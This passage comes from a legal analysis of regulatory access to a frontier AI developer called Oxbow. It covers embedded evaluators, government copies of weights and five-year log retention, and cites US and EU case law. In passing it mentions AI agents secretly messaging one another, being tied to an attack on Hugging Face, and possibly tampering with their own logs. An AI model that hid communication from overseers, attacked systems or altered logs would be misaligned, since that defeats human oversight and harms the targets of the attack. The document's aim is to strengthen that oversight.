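| Expiry | Mostly the EU's necessity step | Access ends on a fixed date unless somebody justifies renewing it |

Expiry has the weakest support. No American case requires an inspection law to lapse, and the *Thompson* ruling allows tracking for as long as a boat is in use. Expiry is still worth including because a court that is unsure whether a search is reasonable will more readily approve one that ends.

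Proof of danger isn't on the list, but the balancing step lets the official ask for more when the risk is better established. CALEA's "reasonably achievable" test similarly weighs the burden on a phone company against public safety, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone on the network is a criminal. A training threshold might be enough to justify test queries and interviews at Oxbow, but a demand that could ruin the company if it went wrong should require a specific finding about its model.

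### An evaluator with a permanent desk

Some American industries already have permanent on-site inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own at every working nuclear power plant, and government meat inspectors work inside slaughterhouses. Unlike Oxbow, those businesses need a federal licence or approval to operate, which brings them within the exception in *Cedar Point*.

*Thompson v. Wilson* is the strongest support for constant oversight of an unlicensed developer, but the tracking in that case, though continuous, was narrow. The First Circuit stressed that the devices reported only time and position, not everything that happened on board. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access sees nearly everything, every day. Even the narrow tracking is controversial. The Manhattan Institute's brief in the case argues that *Burger* allows inspections and was never meant to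 allow surveillance.

A court would probably be more comfortable with access that is either continuous or wide-ranging than with access that is both. Oxbow could continuously send the regulator a narrow set of information, such as the computing power it uses and the alarms its monitoring systems raise. Evaluators could get wide access for limited periods, perhaps six weeks during each major training run. This access would have covered the period when OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another, if that training run was on the schedule.

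Permanent wide access should require a renewable order based on findings from earlier visits, such as a serious fault that Oxbow failed to correct or evidence that its agents tampered with their logs. Where the evaluator's work allows it, a secure remote connection would avoid the physical entry that troubled the Court in *Cedar Point*, though judges haven't settled how that decision applies to a server.

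If Oxbow agrees to a permanent seat, few of these problems arise, because consent makes a search lawful. But if the company agrees only because a statute threatens it with fines, a court may not treat that as consent.

### A copy of the weights in government hands

The Commission already has the power to ask for a model's weights. Whether it may take a copy away depends on whether it needs one, and usually it should not be allowed to. Officials can do almost everything they could do with their own copy if Oxbow is required to keep the weights, send the regulator a fingerprint of the file, and allow supervised tests in a secure room.

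The risks are also out of proportion to the benefit. A confidential copy doesn't destroy Oxbow's trade secret, so under American law the company could not claim that the government had destroyed its property. It could if the file leaked, and the amount could approach the value of the model. Governments lose sensitive data too, as the 2026 breach of the FBI's wiretap systems showed.

The best argument for a copy is that Oxbow might destroy or alter the original. *Patel* suggests a limited answer, since a police officer can guard a hotel register until the hearing. Similarly, if the official had some reason to fear tampering, she could ask for an order sealing the weights where they are, or placing an encrypted copy with a third party so that neither side can open it alone.

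European law permits temporary copying in some inspections. In *Nexans* (2020), the Court of Justice let the Commission copy a company's hard drives and search them in Brussels, with the company's representatives present. But a frontier model is a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services than a drive full of emails. A government that has to test a model on classified computers, perhaps to see whether it helps with building a biological weapon, needs its own copy. It should be able to get one for that test, with a deadline for deleting it and proving the deletion.

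### Five years of logs

A duty to keep logs is the least intrusive of these demands, because nobody outside Oxbow sees the logs until a separate request passes review. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Patel* that its decision didn't affect the duty of hotels to keep guest records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld a law that made banks keep copies of their customers' cheques. The retention period for bank records is also a close match, since American banks now have to keep many of them for five years.

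The burden of keeping transcripts is also modest. If Oxbow's internal agents produce 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, their transcripts take up 40 gigabytes a day. Five years of transcripts would take up about 73 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives at most. Including the files that the agents read or create could multiply this many times, so the law should let the company keep a reference to a large file if it stores the original elsewhere.

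Keeping logs for five years is still harder to justify than keeping them for one. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May 2026, and the company connected the attack on Hugging Face to them 69 days later. A 30-day log would have lost the agents' earliest activity by then, while a one-year log would have kept all of it. Some problems will take longer to surface, such as a fault in one model that its developer passes on to the next. A reasonable law might require Oxbow to keep records of everything its own agents do for one year, and records of incidents, security alerts and major training runs for five.

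Customers' conversations need separate treatment because the privacy at stake is mainly the customers' own. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. Those records didn't even include what people had said. The same court would be very unlikely to allow a five-year archive of everything people typed into Oxbow's model.

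American law is moving in a similar direction. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that demands for smartphone users' location data are searches, even though companies hold the data, as Quinlan (2026) reports in *High Court Remands Geofencing Cases In Wake Of New Rules*. Hans (2018) warned in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that regulators were collecting more and more personal data from companies such as Uber and Airbnb in the name of oversight. A year later, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made home-rental sites hand over data on their hosts every month. Oxbow's agents have no comparable claim to privacy, so the official can ask for their logs without raising the same privacy dispute.
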